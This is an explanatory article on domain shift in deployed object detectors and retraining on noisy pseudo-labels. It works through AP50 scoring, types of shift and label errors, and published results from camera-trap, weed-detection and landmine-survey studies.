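# Domain Shift in Deployed Vision Models and Retraining on Noisy Target Labels

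## Detectors, domains and labels made by a model

An object detector is a model that finds the objects in an image, such as cars and pedestrians, draws a box around each one and assigns it a class. Engineers train detectors on images in which people have already drawn the correct boxes, and the detectors remain accurate on similar images. Accuracy usually drops when the camera is mounted at a different height or the streets are in a different city. Such a difference between the training images and the images in use is called domain shift.

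Having annotators draw new boxes for every new environment is slow and expensive. A cheaper remedy is to retrain the detector on its own detections. A detector still gets many objects right in unfamiliar surroundings, so its detections can stand in for the missing labels, provided that the retraining tolerates their mistakes. Khodabandeh, Vahdat and colleagues (2019) frame the problem as training with noisy labels in *A Robust Learning Approach to Domain Adaptive Object Detection*. How much of the lost accuracy this recovers is an empirical question, and the answer depends a good deal on how one measures the drop.

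### What a detector outputs and how to score it

For an image x, a detector f returns a set of triples, which Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença (2026), in *Generalization Under Scrutiny*, write as

f(x) = {(bᵢ, cᵢ, sᵢ)}, i = 1, …, N(x).

Here bᵢ is a box, cᵢ is a class such as "car", and sᵢ is a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. The number of detections N(x) varies from image to image because the model is not given the number of objects in advance. Unlike an image classifier, which has to give some answer for every image, a detector can also fail by returning nothing where there is an object.

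Evaluators decide whether a predicted box is correct by comparing it with the box a person drew. They use intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If the true box is 100 pixels square and the predicted box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right, the boxes share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. If the error grows to 50 pixels, half of each box still lies inside the other, but the IoU is only 5,000/15,000, or 0.33. The usual pass mark of 0.5 allows a sideways error of about a third of the object's width.

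Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects that the detector finds. Both depend on the score threshold, which is the minimum confidence a detection needs to count. The standard method, described by Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2018) in *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)*, is to vary the threshold, compute precision and recall at each setting, and plot one against the other. The area under the curve is the average precision.

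Suppose a tiny test set contains four cars, A to D, and a detector returns five boxes. Going down the list by score gives the following, with the pass mark at 0.5:

| Score | Best overlap | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | car A, IoU 0.82 | yes | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 0.90 | car B, IoU 0.61 | yes | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 0.70 | car C, IoU 0.34 | no | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
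| 0.60 | car D, IoU 0.55 | yes | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 0.40 | a hedge, IoU 0 | no | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

The inaccurate box on car C counts as a false detection and also leaves the car unfound. Precision fluctuates as it falls, so the usual procedure, described in *DART* (2024), first smooths the curve by taking, at each level of recall, the highest precision at that level or any higher one. The smoothed precision is 1.00 up to a recall of 0.50, then 0.75 up to a recall of 0.75, then zero, because no threshold finds the fourth car. The area under the curve is 0.50 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.69. AP50 is the average of these areas over all classes, normally given on a scale from 0 to 100, so this detector scores 69 on cars.

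An AP score depends heavily on the IoU pass mark. *Driving in the Matrix* (Johnson-Roberson, Barto and colleagues, 2016) uses 0.7, as is typical for cars on one of the driving benchmarks. At 0.7, only the box on car A still counts as correct, and the same five detections score 25. Plain "AP" is usually an average over ten pass marks from 0.5 to 0.95, and it is also well below AP50.

The other feature of AP50 is that only the order of the scores matters, not their values. If every score in the table were halved, AP50 would still be 69, but a rule that keeps only boxes scoring above 0.5 would keep none. So a good AP50 does not guarantee that a box with a score of 0.8 has an 80% chance of being right. Retraining on detections normally relies on a score cut-off like this one.

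### Source and target domains

The source domain is the environment that the detector's original labelled training images came from. The target domain is the environment where people use the detector, and they have images from it but few or no labels. Formally, each domain is a probability distribution over pairs of an image x and its correct labels y, and domain shift means the two distributions differ.

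Most published experiments build their source and target from a small stock of driving datasets:

- **Cityscapes.** Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016), in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, filmed streets from a car in 50 cities, mostly German, and deliberately avoided heavy rain and snow. Detection studies use its 2,975 training and 500 validation images, with eight classes of people and vehicles.
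- **Foggy Cityscapes.** Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, computed artificial fog onto the same scenes from each pixel's estimated distance and carried the labels over unchanged. They made five densities, with visibility from about 600 metres down to 50, and later studies do not all use the same ones.
- **SIM10K.** Johnson-Roberson and colleagues captured 10,000 images from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. Software derives the car boxes from the game's own graphics data, with no human labelling.
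- **KITTI.** Geiger, Lenz and colleagues, in *Vision meets Robotics*, recorded traffic from a station wagon in and around Karlsruhe, in daytime, in the autumn of 2011. The detection set has 7,481 labelled images.
- **BDD100K.** Yu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *BDD100K*, collected 100,000 short videos from drivers in the United States and labelled one frame of each with boxes for ten classes. Tags for weather, scene type and time of day, with day and night about equally common, let researchers cut both a source and a target out of the one dataset.

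*An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (Kouw and Loog, 2018) describes three special cases of how two such collections can differ. In covariate shift, the images look different but the correct labels for any given image stay the same, so P(x) changes while P(y|x) does not. Foggy Cityscapes is a very clear example because it adds fog to the Cityscapes images without changing the scenes or labels.

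In prior shift, objects of each class look the same as before but appear more or less often, so P(y) changes and P(x|y) does not. Cordts and colleagues count 7.0 people and 11.8 vehicles per image in Cityscapes, against 0.8 and 4.1 in KITTI. These two datasets surely differ in appearance as well, and real pairs of datasets nearly always combine more than one kind of shift.

Concept shift is a change in P(y|x), or what a label means. It is routine because every dataset has its own rules for annotators. *Bridging Annotation Gaps* (Kennerlev, Schönlieb and colleagues, 2025) shows that Cityscapes has separate boxes for a cyclist and the bicycle, while two other driving datasets, Waymo and nuImages, treat the pair as one object. The extent of the boxes can differ too. *CityPersons* (2017) points out that the person outlines in Cityscapes cover only what is visible, whereas KITTI's boxes cover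 the full body. If a parked car hides the lower 60% of a pedestrian, the visible-part box has an IoU of 0.4 with the full-body box, so a detector that follows one convention perfectly fails on this pedestrian under the other.

This last kind of change limits what retraining on a model's own detections can achieve. Unlabelled target images show how objects look in the target domain but not which rules its annotators followed, so a detector that relabels KITTI for itself will keep drawing boxes in the style of its source. Khodabandeh and colleagues partly avoid this problem by testing transfer between Cityscapes and KITTI only on cars.

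People who install cameras tend to describe the shift in more practical terms. Khodabandeh and colleagues list viewpoint (the camera's height, angle and distance), background (whatever surrounds the objects, such as snow instead of asphalt), object appearance, scene type (the kind of place, such as a motorway or a residential street) and illumination (night, glare and shadow). None of these corresponds neatly to a single mathematical case. Going from city streets to motorways, for example, changes how the images look and also removes almost all the pedestrians.

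### Measuring the loss and the recovery

Researchers compare an adapted detector with two reference models, which *Align and Distill* (Kay, Haucke and colleagues, 2024) defines. The source-only model is trained only on source data and tested on the target domain. The oracle is trained on true labels from the target domain, which are available in a benchmark but would not be available to a real user. The goal of adaptation is to close the gap between their scores.

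Comparing the adapted detector with its own score in the source domain would be unfair where the target domain is harder. Sakaridis and colleagues define visibility as the distance at which 5% of an object's light still reaches the camera. In fog with a visibility of 150 metres, a car 150 metres away is therefore barely visible, but it still has a box in the labels. Training cannot recover the light lost to the fog. The oracle is a fairer comparison because it is tested on the same foggy images.

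The share of the gap recovered is

(adapted score − source-only score) / (oracle score − source-only score).

Suppose a source-only detector reaches an AP50 of 40 at a new site, the oracle reaches 60, and retraining raises the detector to 50. Retraining has then recovered 10 of the 20 points, or 50%. If retraining had lowered the score to 38, the share would be −10%. The share can also exceed 100%, because the oracle is a model trained on a finite set of images.

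The ratio is unreliable when the source-only and oracle scores are close. At a second site where they are 55 and 58, a gain of 2 points recovers 67% of the gap, and a little noise in either score would change that figure greatly. A weak source-only baseline also inflates the ratio. If the source-only model at the first site had lacked some general training improvement that the adapted model had, and so scored 33 instead of 40, the same adapted score of 50 would appear to recover 63% of the gap. Kay and colleagues therefore require that any technique that needs no target images also be applied to the source-only model and the oracle.

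### Pseudo-labels and self-training

A pseudo-label is a model's prediction on an unlabelled image, used as if it were a true label. Training a model on pseudo-labels from itself, or from an earlier version of itself, is self-training. In its plainest form it runs as follows:

1. Train a detector on the labelled source images.
2. Run it on the unlabelled target images and collect the scored boxes.
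3. Keep the boxes that score above a threshold (Kay and colleagues report that earlier work commonly uses 0.8) and throw the others away.
4. Train again, treating the remaining boxes as correct labels for the target images, usually with the labelled source images mixed in.
5. Optionally, go back to step 2 with the new detector.

Many later methods label and train at the same time, with one copy of the model (the teacher) producing labels for another (the student).

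It is not obvious why this should help, since the new labels contain only what the first detector could already find. Changing the threshold replaces one kind of error with another. At 0.8, two of the five boxes in the table remain, both good labels, but cars C and D have none. At 0.5, car D gains a label, but car C gets a box in the wrong place. At 0.3, the hedge is also labelled as a car. No threshold in the example gives four correct labels. Kay and colleagues name this sensitivity to the threshold as a source of errors that harm self-training.

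### Four ways for a box to be wrong

*Universal Noise Annotation* (Ryoo, Jo and colleagues, 2023) sorts the errors in detection labels into four kinds. A detector from another city might, for example, label a street photograph that shows a bus at its stop, a woman crossing the road, a boy on a scooter in the shade of a tree, and a poster of a car on the bus shelter.

- The bus gets a well-fitting box with the class "truck". This is a wrong class.
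- The woman gets a box that ends at her waist: right class, badly placed box.
- The boy gets no box, so he is a missed object.
- The poster gets a box marked "car", which makes it a false object. Ryoo and colleagues give a similar case from real datasets, a truck icon on a traffic sign with the label "truck".

Leaving the boy unlabelled also harms training, even though it adds no false box. Faster R-CNN, the detector in many of these studies, evaluates many candidate regions in each image. Candidates that match a labelled box become examples of its class, and training draws its background examples from the rest. Omitting the boy's box therefore amounts to labelling him as background, and training pushes the detector to give a low score to anything that looks like a boy on a scooter in the shade.

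The way training examples are selected can make this problem worse. Khodabandeh and colleagues describe how Faster R-CNN adds "hard negatives" to its training set, which are regions labelled as background that the model finds difficult to recognise as such. A child whom the detector only just missed is likely to be selected as one. In image classification, someone unsure of a pseudo-label can drop the whole image and lose only that example. Dropping an uncertain box in detection leaves the image in the training set, with any object in that box wrongly treated as background.

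Ryoo and colleagues tested the effect of each kind of label error by training Faster R-CNN on corrupted labels for COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. With clean labels, the detector reached an AP50 of 58.1 and an AP of 37.4, the stricter measure averaged over ten overlap thresholds. At a noise level of 20%, wrong classes lowered AP by 2.4 points, badly placed boxes by 2.0, missed objects by 1.3 and false objects by 0.9. These losses add up to 6.6 points, but combining all four errors, each at 20%, lowered AP by 10.8. At 5%, the combined loss was 1.7 points, no more than the sum of the separate losses. At 40%, the combined errors reduced AP to 1.0.

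These figures probably understate the danger in self-training, especially for missed objects. Ryoo and colleagues applied noise at random and drew the wrong classes evenly from all the others, so that the benchmark would suit any dataset. Under random noise, if the label for one pedestrian in shade is missing, many similar pedestrians in the training set are still labelled correctly, and those examples outweigh the error. A detector in a new environment repeats the same mistake. If it cannot detect people in shade, it leaves them out of every shaded image, so the target labels contain hardly any examples that could correct it.

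## What happens when detectors meet new sites

The accuracy a model loses in new surroundings varies widely, even for one model doing one task. Much of the field evidence comes from camera traps, which are cameras fixed to a tree or post that take a picture when something moves in front of them. Each camera photographs the same bushes and patch of ground thousands of times, so a model trained on its pictures can learn to associate a species with the background as well as with the animal. The model then does well on new pictures from the same cameras and worse on pictures from elsewhere. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (Fergus, 2026) cites a test by Schneider and colleagues on images from Parks Canada. Their best classifier correctly identified 95.6% of images from its training locations and 68.7% of images from other locations.

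A model's published score often covers only the cameras that supplied its training images. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (Fergus, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) reports an AP50 of 98.4 for a detector of British mammals and birds. The test images came from the same pool of sites and cameras as the training images, and the paper leaves testing at new sites to future work.

Hitchcock, Tollington and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing the Accuracy and Efficiency of Camera Trap Image Analysis*, tested an older British model on images that volunteers had collected around Chester Zoo, mostly in their gardens. The sample was small (234 records from 170 camera surveys), and most of the animals were hedgehogs. When the model labelled something as a hedgehog it was usually right (precision above 0.80), but it found fewer than half of the hedgehogs. With a confidence cut-off of 0.95, recall fell to 0.12.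 Using the detections above that cut-off as pseudo-labels would have put nearly nine in ten hedgehogs into the training data as background. Retraining the model on 2,341 more human-labelled images improved the scores substantially, but hedgehog recall stayed low.

A detector can stay accurate at a new site. According to AIhub's *Wildlife researchers train AI to better identify animal species* (2025), a model for bighorn sheep was about as accurate at new sites within its region as at its training sites, as long as the backgrounds in its training images were varied enough.

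### One general model at 546 cameras

*Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (Jeon, Tian and colleagues, 2026) examines species recognition at individual cameras over months. Its benchmark, StreamTrap, draws on 17 public datasets and covers 546 cameras, each with more than 1,000 images spread over at least six months.

Two models process each image. MegaDetector, an open detector, draws boxes around animals without naming the species, and a classifier then names the species from the cropped image. StreamTrap evaluates only the classifier. It includes only images in which MegaDetector found an animal with a confidence above 0.8, so animals that MegaDetector missed do not lower any score.

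The researchers identified species with BioCLIP 2, a general model trained on images of living things from around the world. It compares a picture with written species names and picks the closest match, so it can work at a new camera without any training there. The researchers gave it a list of the species known to occur at each camera. They computed accuracy for each species and averaged the results, so deer and foxes count equally even at a camera with 5,000 deer and 50 foxes.

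Average accuracy over all the cameras was 84.3%, but it varied widely between them. The model scored above 90% at 161 cameras and between 50% and 80% at another 162. Its confidence only moderately predicted its accuracy at a given camera, so someone setting up a new one could not reliably tell in advance whether the model would be accurate enough. Without the species lists, the model had to choose among all 1,096 classes in the benchmark, and its accuracy on ten cameras fell from 82.5% to 37.8%.

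**Updating on the camera's own images.** When a model does poorly at a camera, the obvious remedy is to train it on labelled images from that camera. Jeon and colleagues divided each camera's record into periods of about 30 days. After each period, they retrained BioCLIP 2 on all the labelled images so far, then tested it on the next period. They first used the simplest method, updating all the model's weights with the standard training loss, at 20 cameras chosen to range from easy to hard.

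Accuracy fell at all 20 cameras. The average was 75.8% without any update and 53.2% after updating, and the worst camera dropped from 66.0% to 11.4%. The updates used the datasets' own species labels, so the drop can be explained without the kind of label noise that pseudo-labels introduce.

Jeon and colleagues blame two features of the data. The first is the imbalance between species. At an average camera, the two most common species together have roughly 4,500 images, about 71% of the total, while the two rarest have about 49. A model can do well on such a training set by favouring the common animals, but it then does badly on a test that weights all species equally.

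The other is that the mix of animals changes from one period to the next. The researchers measure this with

TCDS = (1/(n − 1)) Σⱼ Σ꜀ |pⱼ(c) − pⱼ₊₁(c)|,

where n is the number of periods and pⱼ(c) is the share of images in period j that show species c. If a camera records 60% deer and 40% foxes in one month and 20% deer and 80% foxes in the next, that pair of months contributes 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. The value is 0 when the mix never changes and 2 when consecutive periods have no species in common. Two cameras that the researchers show as examples score 0.12 and 0.77. This is a prior shift inside a single site, and backgrounds change along with it as plants grow and the weather turns.

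Changes over time cannot be the whole explanation, though. Jeon and colleagues also trained an oracle for each camera on labelled images from every period at once. With plain training, even the oracle was less accurate than the untouched general model at 214 of the 546 cameras.

**A more careful update.** The researchers then changed the training in two ways. They froze the original weights and trained only small added matrices, a technique called LoRA, which limits how much of the general model's knowledge an update can overwrite. They also replaced the standard loss with the balanced softmax loss,

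L = −log( n_y exp(η_y) / Σ꜀ n꜀ exp(η꜀) ),

where y is the correct species, η꜀ is the model's score for species c and n꜀ is the number of training images of that species. Under the standard loss, if most training pictures show deer, the model can reduce its loss by raising the deer score on every picture. Here the factor n꜀ already gives deer that advantage, so the scores themselves only have to reflect what the animal looks like. The counts play no part when the model is in use.

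Neither the new loss nor LoRA helped much alone. In a test with oracles at 20 cameras, plain training reached 85.9%, the new loss 85.1% and LoRA 86.0%, but the two together reached 90.3%. Together they also improved the month-by-month updates at the 20 cameras in the earlier test, raising the average to 82.2%. The unadapted model had 75.8% there and an oracle trained with the same recipe had 90.4%, so the updates closed about 44% of the gap.

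The update raised accuracy by an average of 19 points at the six cameras where the general model had been weakest, but lowered it by about 2 points at the six where that model had been strongest. Five of the 20 cameras did worse with the update than without it.

Even with the careful recipe, updating hurt performance at some cameras. The oracle beat the general model at 474 of the 546 cameras and fell short at 72, mostly by five points or less. Sixteen cameras lost between five and ten points, which Jeon and colleagues attribute mainly to blurred, badly exposed or noisy training images. Another six lost more than ten points. Their training and test images differed sharply, for example with mostly daytime images in training and mostly night images in testing.

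Rare species are a more worrying case, because they are often the ones ecologists care about most. The main results leave out any species with fewer than ten images in a period. When the researchers included these species in the test at ten cameras, the oracle scored lowest, at 66.8%, even though it had the most training on each site. The general model scored 73.1%, and the month-by-month model scored about the same, at 73.4%.

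Stopping updates early can also leave a model worse than if it had never been updated. At eight cameras with more than a year of records, a model updated on the first quarter of the record and then frozen scored 73.1% on later images, compared with 76.2% with no updating. Continuing the updates through three quarters of the record raised the score to 82.7%.

The owner of a camera must therefore decide each month whether to update its model, and Jeon and colleagues found no good way to decide. They assembled a set of cases in which half of the updates would help and half would harm. Harmful updates lowered accuracy from 86.2% to 65.3%, while helpful ones raised it from 64.6% to 89.6%. They tested two automatic rules, one based on the model's confidence and the other on how much the new images differed from earlier ones. Both rules chose correctly 47–48% of the time, no better than chance.

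Some methods repair an update afterwards, such as averaging the new weights with the original ones or going back to the model from an earlier month. At 50 further cameras, the best repair for each camera raised average accuracy from 79.8% to 86.7%, close to the oracle's 87.0%. However, the settings were chosen using the labels of the future test images, which no user would have, so 86.7% is an upper limit.

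### Regional models in Kenya, Namibia and Malawi

StreamTrap leaves out animals that the detector misses, and at new sites these misses can be the larger problem. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (Fergus, 2026) compared four open models on 31,131 camera-trap images from Kenyan savanna, Namibian desert and Malawian woodland. The regional models among them had not been trained on images from any of the three datasets.

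The test focused mainly on DeepFaune-SSA, which combines MegaDetector with a classifier for 33 kinds of sub-Saharan animal. Fergus trained the classifier on 52,292 regional images, starting from DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model. Two other models, YOLOv10x and YOLO26x, were trained on the same images but detect and classify animals in a single pass. The fourth model was SpeciesNet, Google's global model with more than 2,000 labels.

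| Model | Images in which it found an animal | Images with the correct species |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFaune-SSA | 98.4% | 90.1% |
| YOLOv10x | 76.6% | 55.6% |
| YOLO26x | 75.5% | 54.7% |
| SpeciesNet | 97.7% | 53.0% |

DeepFaune-SSA did about equally well in all three countries, with accuracy between 89.4% and 91.3%. How much its performance dropped from the training projects to these new sites is hard to state exactly, because the two sets of results use different measures. The closest comparison is the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged over species. The classifier alone scored 0.991 on held-out images from the training projects, and the complete system scored 0.902 on the new datasets. Part of that difference comes from animals that MegaDetector missed, which are not counted in the 0.991.

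The two YOLO models found no animal in about a quarter of the images. When they did find one, they named it correctly 72% of the time. Fergus gives no scores for them on familiar sites, so the test shows that they work poorly in these places but not how much their performance dropped. Fergus attributes their deficit to the one-pass design, reasoning that the regional training images were the same. The comparison is not quite fair, because DeepFaune-SSA also benefits from MegaDetector, which other teams had trained on millions of images from many projects. The result fits equally well with the view that finding animals in new places requires training images from many places, whatever the design.

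SpeciesNet failed in a different way. It found nearly every animal but named the species in only 57% of images, and 93.6% of those names were right. In most of the remaining images it gave a correct but broader answer, such as "bovidae family" for a buffalo. Fergus counted these as errors because the purpose was to alert rangers to particular species. The same outputs would look much better in a survey that only needs to separate antelopes from cats.

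The choice of labels used for scoring can change which model does better. In *Standing on Open Shoulders*, Fergus reports that a version of DeepFaune retrained for British species classified 88.8% of 20,212 volunteer images correctly, while the standard European version and SpeciesNet both scored below 60%. The European version uses coarser labels, which do not separate red squirrels from grey ones. When Fergus scored both DeepFaune models on those labels, the standard version was slightly ahead, at 91.4%, so most of its apparent failure in Britain came from the difference in labels.

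Every image in the African test contained an animal, so the test does not measure false alarms on empty pictures, which are common in camera-trap work. Missed animals still matter a great deal at some sites that use these models. Fergus reports that at one Kenyan site running YOLO26x, an elephant detection opens a valve on the water supply to a shared well.

### Weeds in a different field

*On the Transferability of Agricultural Weed Detection Under Cross-Field Distribution Shift* (Prabhakar, Tenali and colleagues, 2026) covers detectors in the strict sense, scored by AP50. It reports same-field and cross-field results for nine combinations of fields, using four datasets. Two are drone surveys from the same region of Mississippi, both flown at 25 feet, one over soybean and one over cotton. The others are CoFly, with 207 drone images, and CottonWeedDet12, with 5,648 photographs taken at ground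 level.

They trained a Faster R-CNN detector on each source and tested it on each of three targets. They then tried to adapt it to unlabelled target images using Kay and colleagues' Align and Distill software. The adapted scores below are for the software's self-training method, in which the teacher model changes slowly as the student model learns.

| Source → target | Source-only AP50 | Oracle AP50 | AP50 after self-training | Share of gap recovered |
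|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton → soybean | 57.8 | 76.8 | 50.3 | −39% |
| CoFly → soybean | 4.1 | 76.8 | 16.7 | 17% |
| CottonWeedDet12 → soybean | 6.0 | 76.8 | 9.6 | 5% |
| Soybean → cotton | 7.5 | 37.4 | 8.2 | 2% |
| CoFly → cotton | 1.3 | 37.4 | 1.6 | 1% |
| CottonWeedDet12 → cotton | 1.5 | 37.4 | 3.9 | 7% |
| Cotton → CottonWeedDet12 | 31.8 | 94.5 | 42.3 | 17% |
| Soybean → CottonWeedDet12 | 18.8 | 94.5 | 36.9 | 24% |
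| CoFly → CottonWeedDet12 | 14.3 | 94.5 | 6.3 | −10% |

Six of the nine source-only scores are below 15, which is close to useless. Prabhakar and colleagues found that the two best transfers were between datasets that shared either weed species or apparent plant size. Differences in size probably explain much of the poor transfer elsewhere, since the weeds' bounding boxes differ in scale by nearly three orders of magnitude across the four datasets.

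The direction of transfer also matters. The cotton detector reaches three quarters of the oracle's score on soybean, while the soybean detector reaches only a fifth of the oracle's score on cotton. The cotton detector even scores higher on soybean (57.8) than on its own field (37.4), because the cotton images are harder. An oracle still scores 19 points higher than the cotton detector on soybean, so comparing the detector's own two scores would hide the loss from changing fields.

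Self-training helped in seven of the nine cases, but it never recovered more than a quarter of the gap, and it made results worse on the pair that had transferred best. Feature alignment did even worse on that pair, at 42.8. Both methods benefited from labelled target images that a real user would lack, which the researchers used to choose which saved version of each adapted model to test. However, the researchers ran the software with its default settings and acknowledge that tuning might improve the results.

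A few correct labels helped more, at least on soybean. Training the cotton detector further on five labelled soybean tiles (640 × 640 pixels each) raised its AP50 from 57.8 to 66.7, and 25 tiles raised it to 80.0. That was slightly above the oracle, evidently because the detector had also learned from cotton images, which the oracle had never trained on. Even the CottonWeedDet12 detector, which started at 6.0, reached 40.9 with five soybean tiles and 65.4 with 25. Both detectors needed more labels than these tiles contained, because here too the researchers used a labelled validation set to choose which version to test.

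A few labelled tiles barely improved the soybean detector on cotton. Its score rose from 7.5 to 9.4 with 25 labelled tiles and reached 35.1 only with the whole training set. A user cannot know beforehand whether a few labelled tiles will be enough for their field.

### Landmines in a different country

A weed detector that misses plants wastes some herbicide or crop, but an object missed in a survey for surface landmines may injure someone. In *SULAND_v2*, Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026) tested 35 detectors from nine families on two types of small mine, using inert objects or replicas filmed at close range. They trained all the detectors on 22,756 images from Italy, then tested them on 3,743 other Italian images and on 4,436 images from the United States, where the terrain, vegetation, camera angle and distance were different and the mines varied in size and colour.

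Every detector scored lower on the American images, but the losses ranged from 8 to 64 AP50 points, and the detectors' ranking changed almost completely.

| Detector | Parameters (millions) | AP50 in Italy (rank of 35) | AP50 in the US (rank of 35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv12-Small | 9 | 90.8 (1st) | 47.0 (15th) |
| YOLO11-Large | 25 | 90.6 (2nd) | 52.9 (6th) |
| YOLO11-XLarge | 57 | 89.9 (5th) | 43.8 (20th) |
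| RF-DETR-Large | 135 | 88.0 (18th) | 79.9 (1st) |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 60 | 86.5 (23rd) | 74.6 (2nd) |
| D-FINE-Large | 31 | 77.7 (33rd) | 56.9 (5th) |

YOLOv12-Small beat RF-DETR-Large by less than 3 points in Italy but trailed it by 33 points in the United States, so someone choosing by the Italian score would have picked the weaker detector for the American images. With confidence thresholds set on Italian images, RF-DETR-Large found 67.5% of the American mines and YOLOv12-Small found 39.7%.

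Larger models do not reliably perform better abroad. RF-DETR-Large, the largest of the 35 models, had the highest American score, and in the YOLO26 family the score rose with each step up in size. But YOLO11-XLarge scored lower than YOLO11-Large, D-FINE-XLarge scored 12 points lower than D-FINE-Large, and the lowest American score, 18.7, came from a model with 65 million parameters.

RF-DETR's success may be partly due to DINOv2, the general-purpose vision model on which it is built, but Faster R-CNN came second and third without it. Lekhak and colleagues say that their experiments do not isolate the cause. The ranking also rests on one training run per detector and on ten American video sequences, in which neighbouring frames look much alike, so small differences between detectors mean little.

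The same study shows that label errors can contribute to an apparent collapse in accuracy. SULAND_v2 is a corrected version of an earlier dataset in which the American labels had the class numbers for the two mine types swapped, so a detector that correctly found and identified a mine in those images got no credit.

Lekhak and colleagues trained five sizes of YOLOv8 on the original labels. The models' average AP50 was 69.4 in Italy and 10.1 in the United States, an apparent loss of 59 points. The researchers then swapped the American class numbers back and rescored the same detections. The American average rose to 35.0, so about 25 points of the apparent domain shift came from a mistake in a label file.

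The Italian labels had problems too, mainly missing mines, boxes around nothing and loose boxes. After the team redrew them and retrained the detectors, the averages were 87.5 in Italy and 42.9 in the United States. The real loss in this comparison is therefore about 45 points, which is still severe. The correction raised both scores and changed the gap between them, and nobody could have predicted the net effect without checking the images by hand.

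### Many changes at once

Researchers can rarely tell which difference between two sites caused a loss. The Italian and American mine images differ in ground, plants, light, camera position and objects all at once. They also differ in the share of images that contain a mine, which is 27% in the Italian test set and 81% in the American one. Images without mines give a detector more chances to raise a false alarm, so having fewer of them probably raises the American scores and hides some of the loss. The weed datasets differ in crop, weed species, height and camera. StreamTrap keeps the location constant, but the seasons still change the vegetation, the length of the nights and the animals in front of the camera.

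Adaptation cannot always repair the loss. The weed and StreamTrap studies include oracles, which are detectors trained on images from the new site. The mine study has no detector trained on American images, so some of its 45-point loss may remain after any amount of training, for instance on mines half hidden by grass. The African test has no oracle either.

A new site can look easier than it is if some of the test images were also used in training. Fergus found that 1,039 of the 21,640 candidate images from British volunteers were also in the training archive, and removed them along with every sequence they belonged to.

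The published cases are also a poor guide to how often deployed models fail. Measuring accuracy at a new site requires labelled images from that site, and most people who use a ready-made model do so to avoid labelling. The sites that do get measured are not typical either. StreamTrap required cameras with more than 1,000 usable images, which excludes places where animals seldom pass. Researchers who study domain shift look for pairs of datasets that differ, which pushes the published losses up. Developers who release a model often report its score on familiar sites, which pushes the losses down, and several of the wildlife tests come from people who built the models. Averaging the published losses would not cancel out these biases.

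## Experiments that change viewpoint, lighting, background or scene

Field tests seldom show why a detector loses accuracy at a new site, because many conditions change at once. To separate the causes, researchers edit photographs, render one scene in several ways with a simulator, or select real images that differ in only one way. Some of these experiments also show which part of the detector fails, and therefore what kind of errors its pseudo-labels will contain.

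Most detectors work in three steps. They turn the image into numerical features, pick out candidate boxes where an object might be, and then give each candidate a class, a score and a more exact position. Faster R-CNN has a separate component that proposes the candidates. Other designs build this step into a grid of positions or a fixed number of "queries", each of which can claim one object. Deshmukh and colleagues write the dependence between the steps as

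P(y | x) = ∫ P(y | b, x) P(b | x) db,

where x is a target image, b stands for the candidate boxes and y for the final detections. If no candidate forms on 20 of 100 pedestrians, the last step can find at most 80 of them, and retraining that step alone cannot raise the limit.

### Background and object placement

The features a detector computes for an object also include information about its surroundings. Boats in training photographs are nearly always on water, so the detector learns to treat water as evidence for a boat. If a boat is moved from the water to a trailer in a car park, the detector loses that part of the evidence even though the boat's own pixels are unchanged.

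*ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) tested this dependence by editing 4,952 photographs from COCO. One group of edits moved, rotated, shrank or enlarged a single object in each photograph and filled the hole it left using LaMa, a model that continues the surrounding texture. Another group left the objects unchanged and replaced everything around them with a plain colour, a smooth gradient, blurry noise or a photograph of another place.

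They ran five detectors on the results without retraining: Faster R-CNN, the one-pass detector YOLO26M, and three detectors from the query-based DETR family (Deformable DETR, RF-DETR and D-FINE). They ignored detections scoring below 0.25 when counting missed objects and false detections.

Each kind of edit came in several severities, such as four angles of rotation. The researchers summarise a detector's robustness as the relative area under the severity curve,

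rAUC = 1 / (P₀ (sₖ − s₁)) × Σᵢ ½ (P(sᵢ) + P(sᵢ₊₁)) (sᵢ₊₁ − sᵢ),

where P(sᵢ) is the AP50 at severity sᵢ, P₀ is the AP50 on the unedited photographs, and the sum runs over neighbouring severities from s₁ to sₖ. In other words, it is the average height of the curve as a fraction of the normal score. If a detector normally scores 60 and drops to 54, 48 and 30 at three evenly spaced severities, the average height is 45 and the rAUC is 0.75. A value of 1 means that the edits cost nothing on average.

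The table gives averages over the five detectors. The first four rows cover only the edited object, and the other rows cover every object in the image.

| Edit | rAUC | Missed objects | False detections | All detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object enlarged | 1.05 | −8.5% | +4.7% | +4.6% |
| Object moved | 0.94 | +16.4% | −19.8% | −9.3% |
| Object shrunk | 0.81 | +106.2% | −17.9% | −18.9% |
| Object rotated | 0.57 | +93.5% | +6.1% | −30.2% |
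| Plain colour behind | 0.95 | +13.3% | −41.4% | −15.8% |
| Gradient behind | 0.91 | +19.6% | −36.8% | −17.2% |
| Blurry noise behind | 0.82 | +32.4% | −52.2% | −27.6% |

(The paper's summary prints the 16.4% for moved objects with a minus sign, but its results for the individual detectors average to an increase.)

Moving an object within the same photograph lowers accuracy only slightly. A moved cow is usually still in its field, so the test measures the effect of position more than that of background. Rotation lowers accuracy the most, even though the object keeps its place and size. Accuracy falls sharply at 45° and 90° and partly recovers at 180°, where the object is upside down but its main lines keep their usual orientation.

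Zlotnikov and colleagues treat rotation as a change in how an object relates to its scene, but rotation also changes the object's own appearance to the network. A detector trained only on upright horses might fail on a sideways one even against a blank wall. The experiment does not separate these two effects, so the 0.57 is poor evidence about background.

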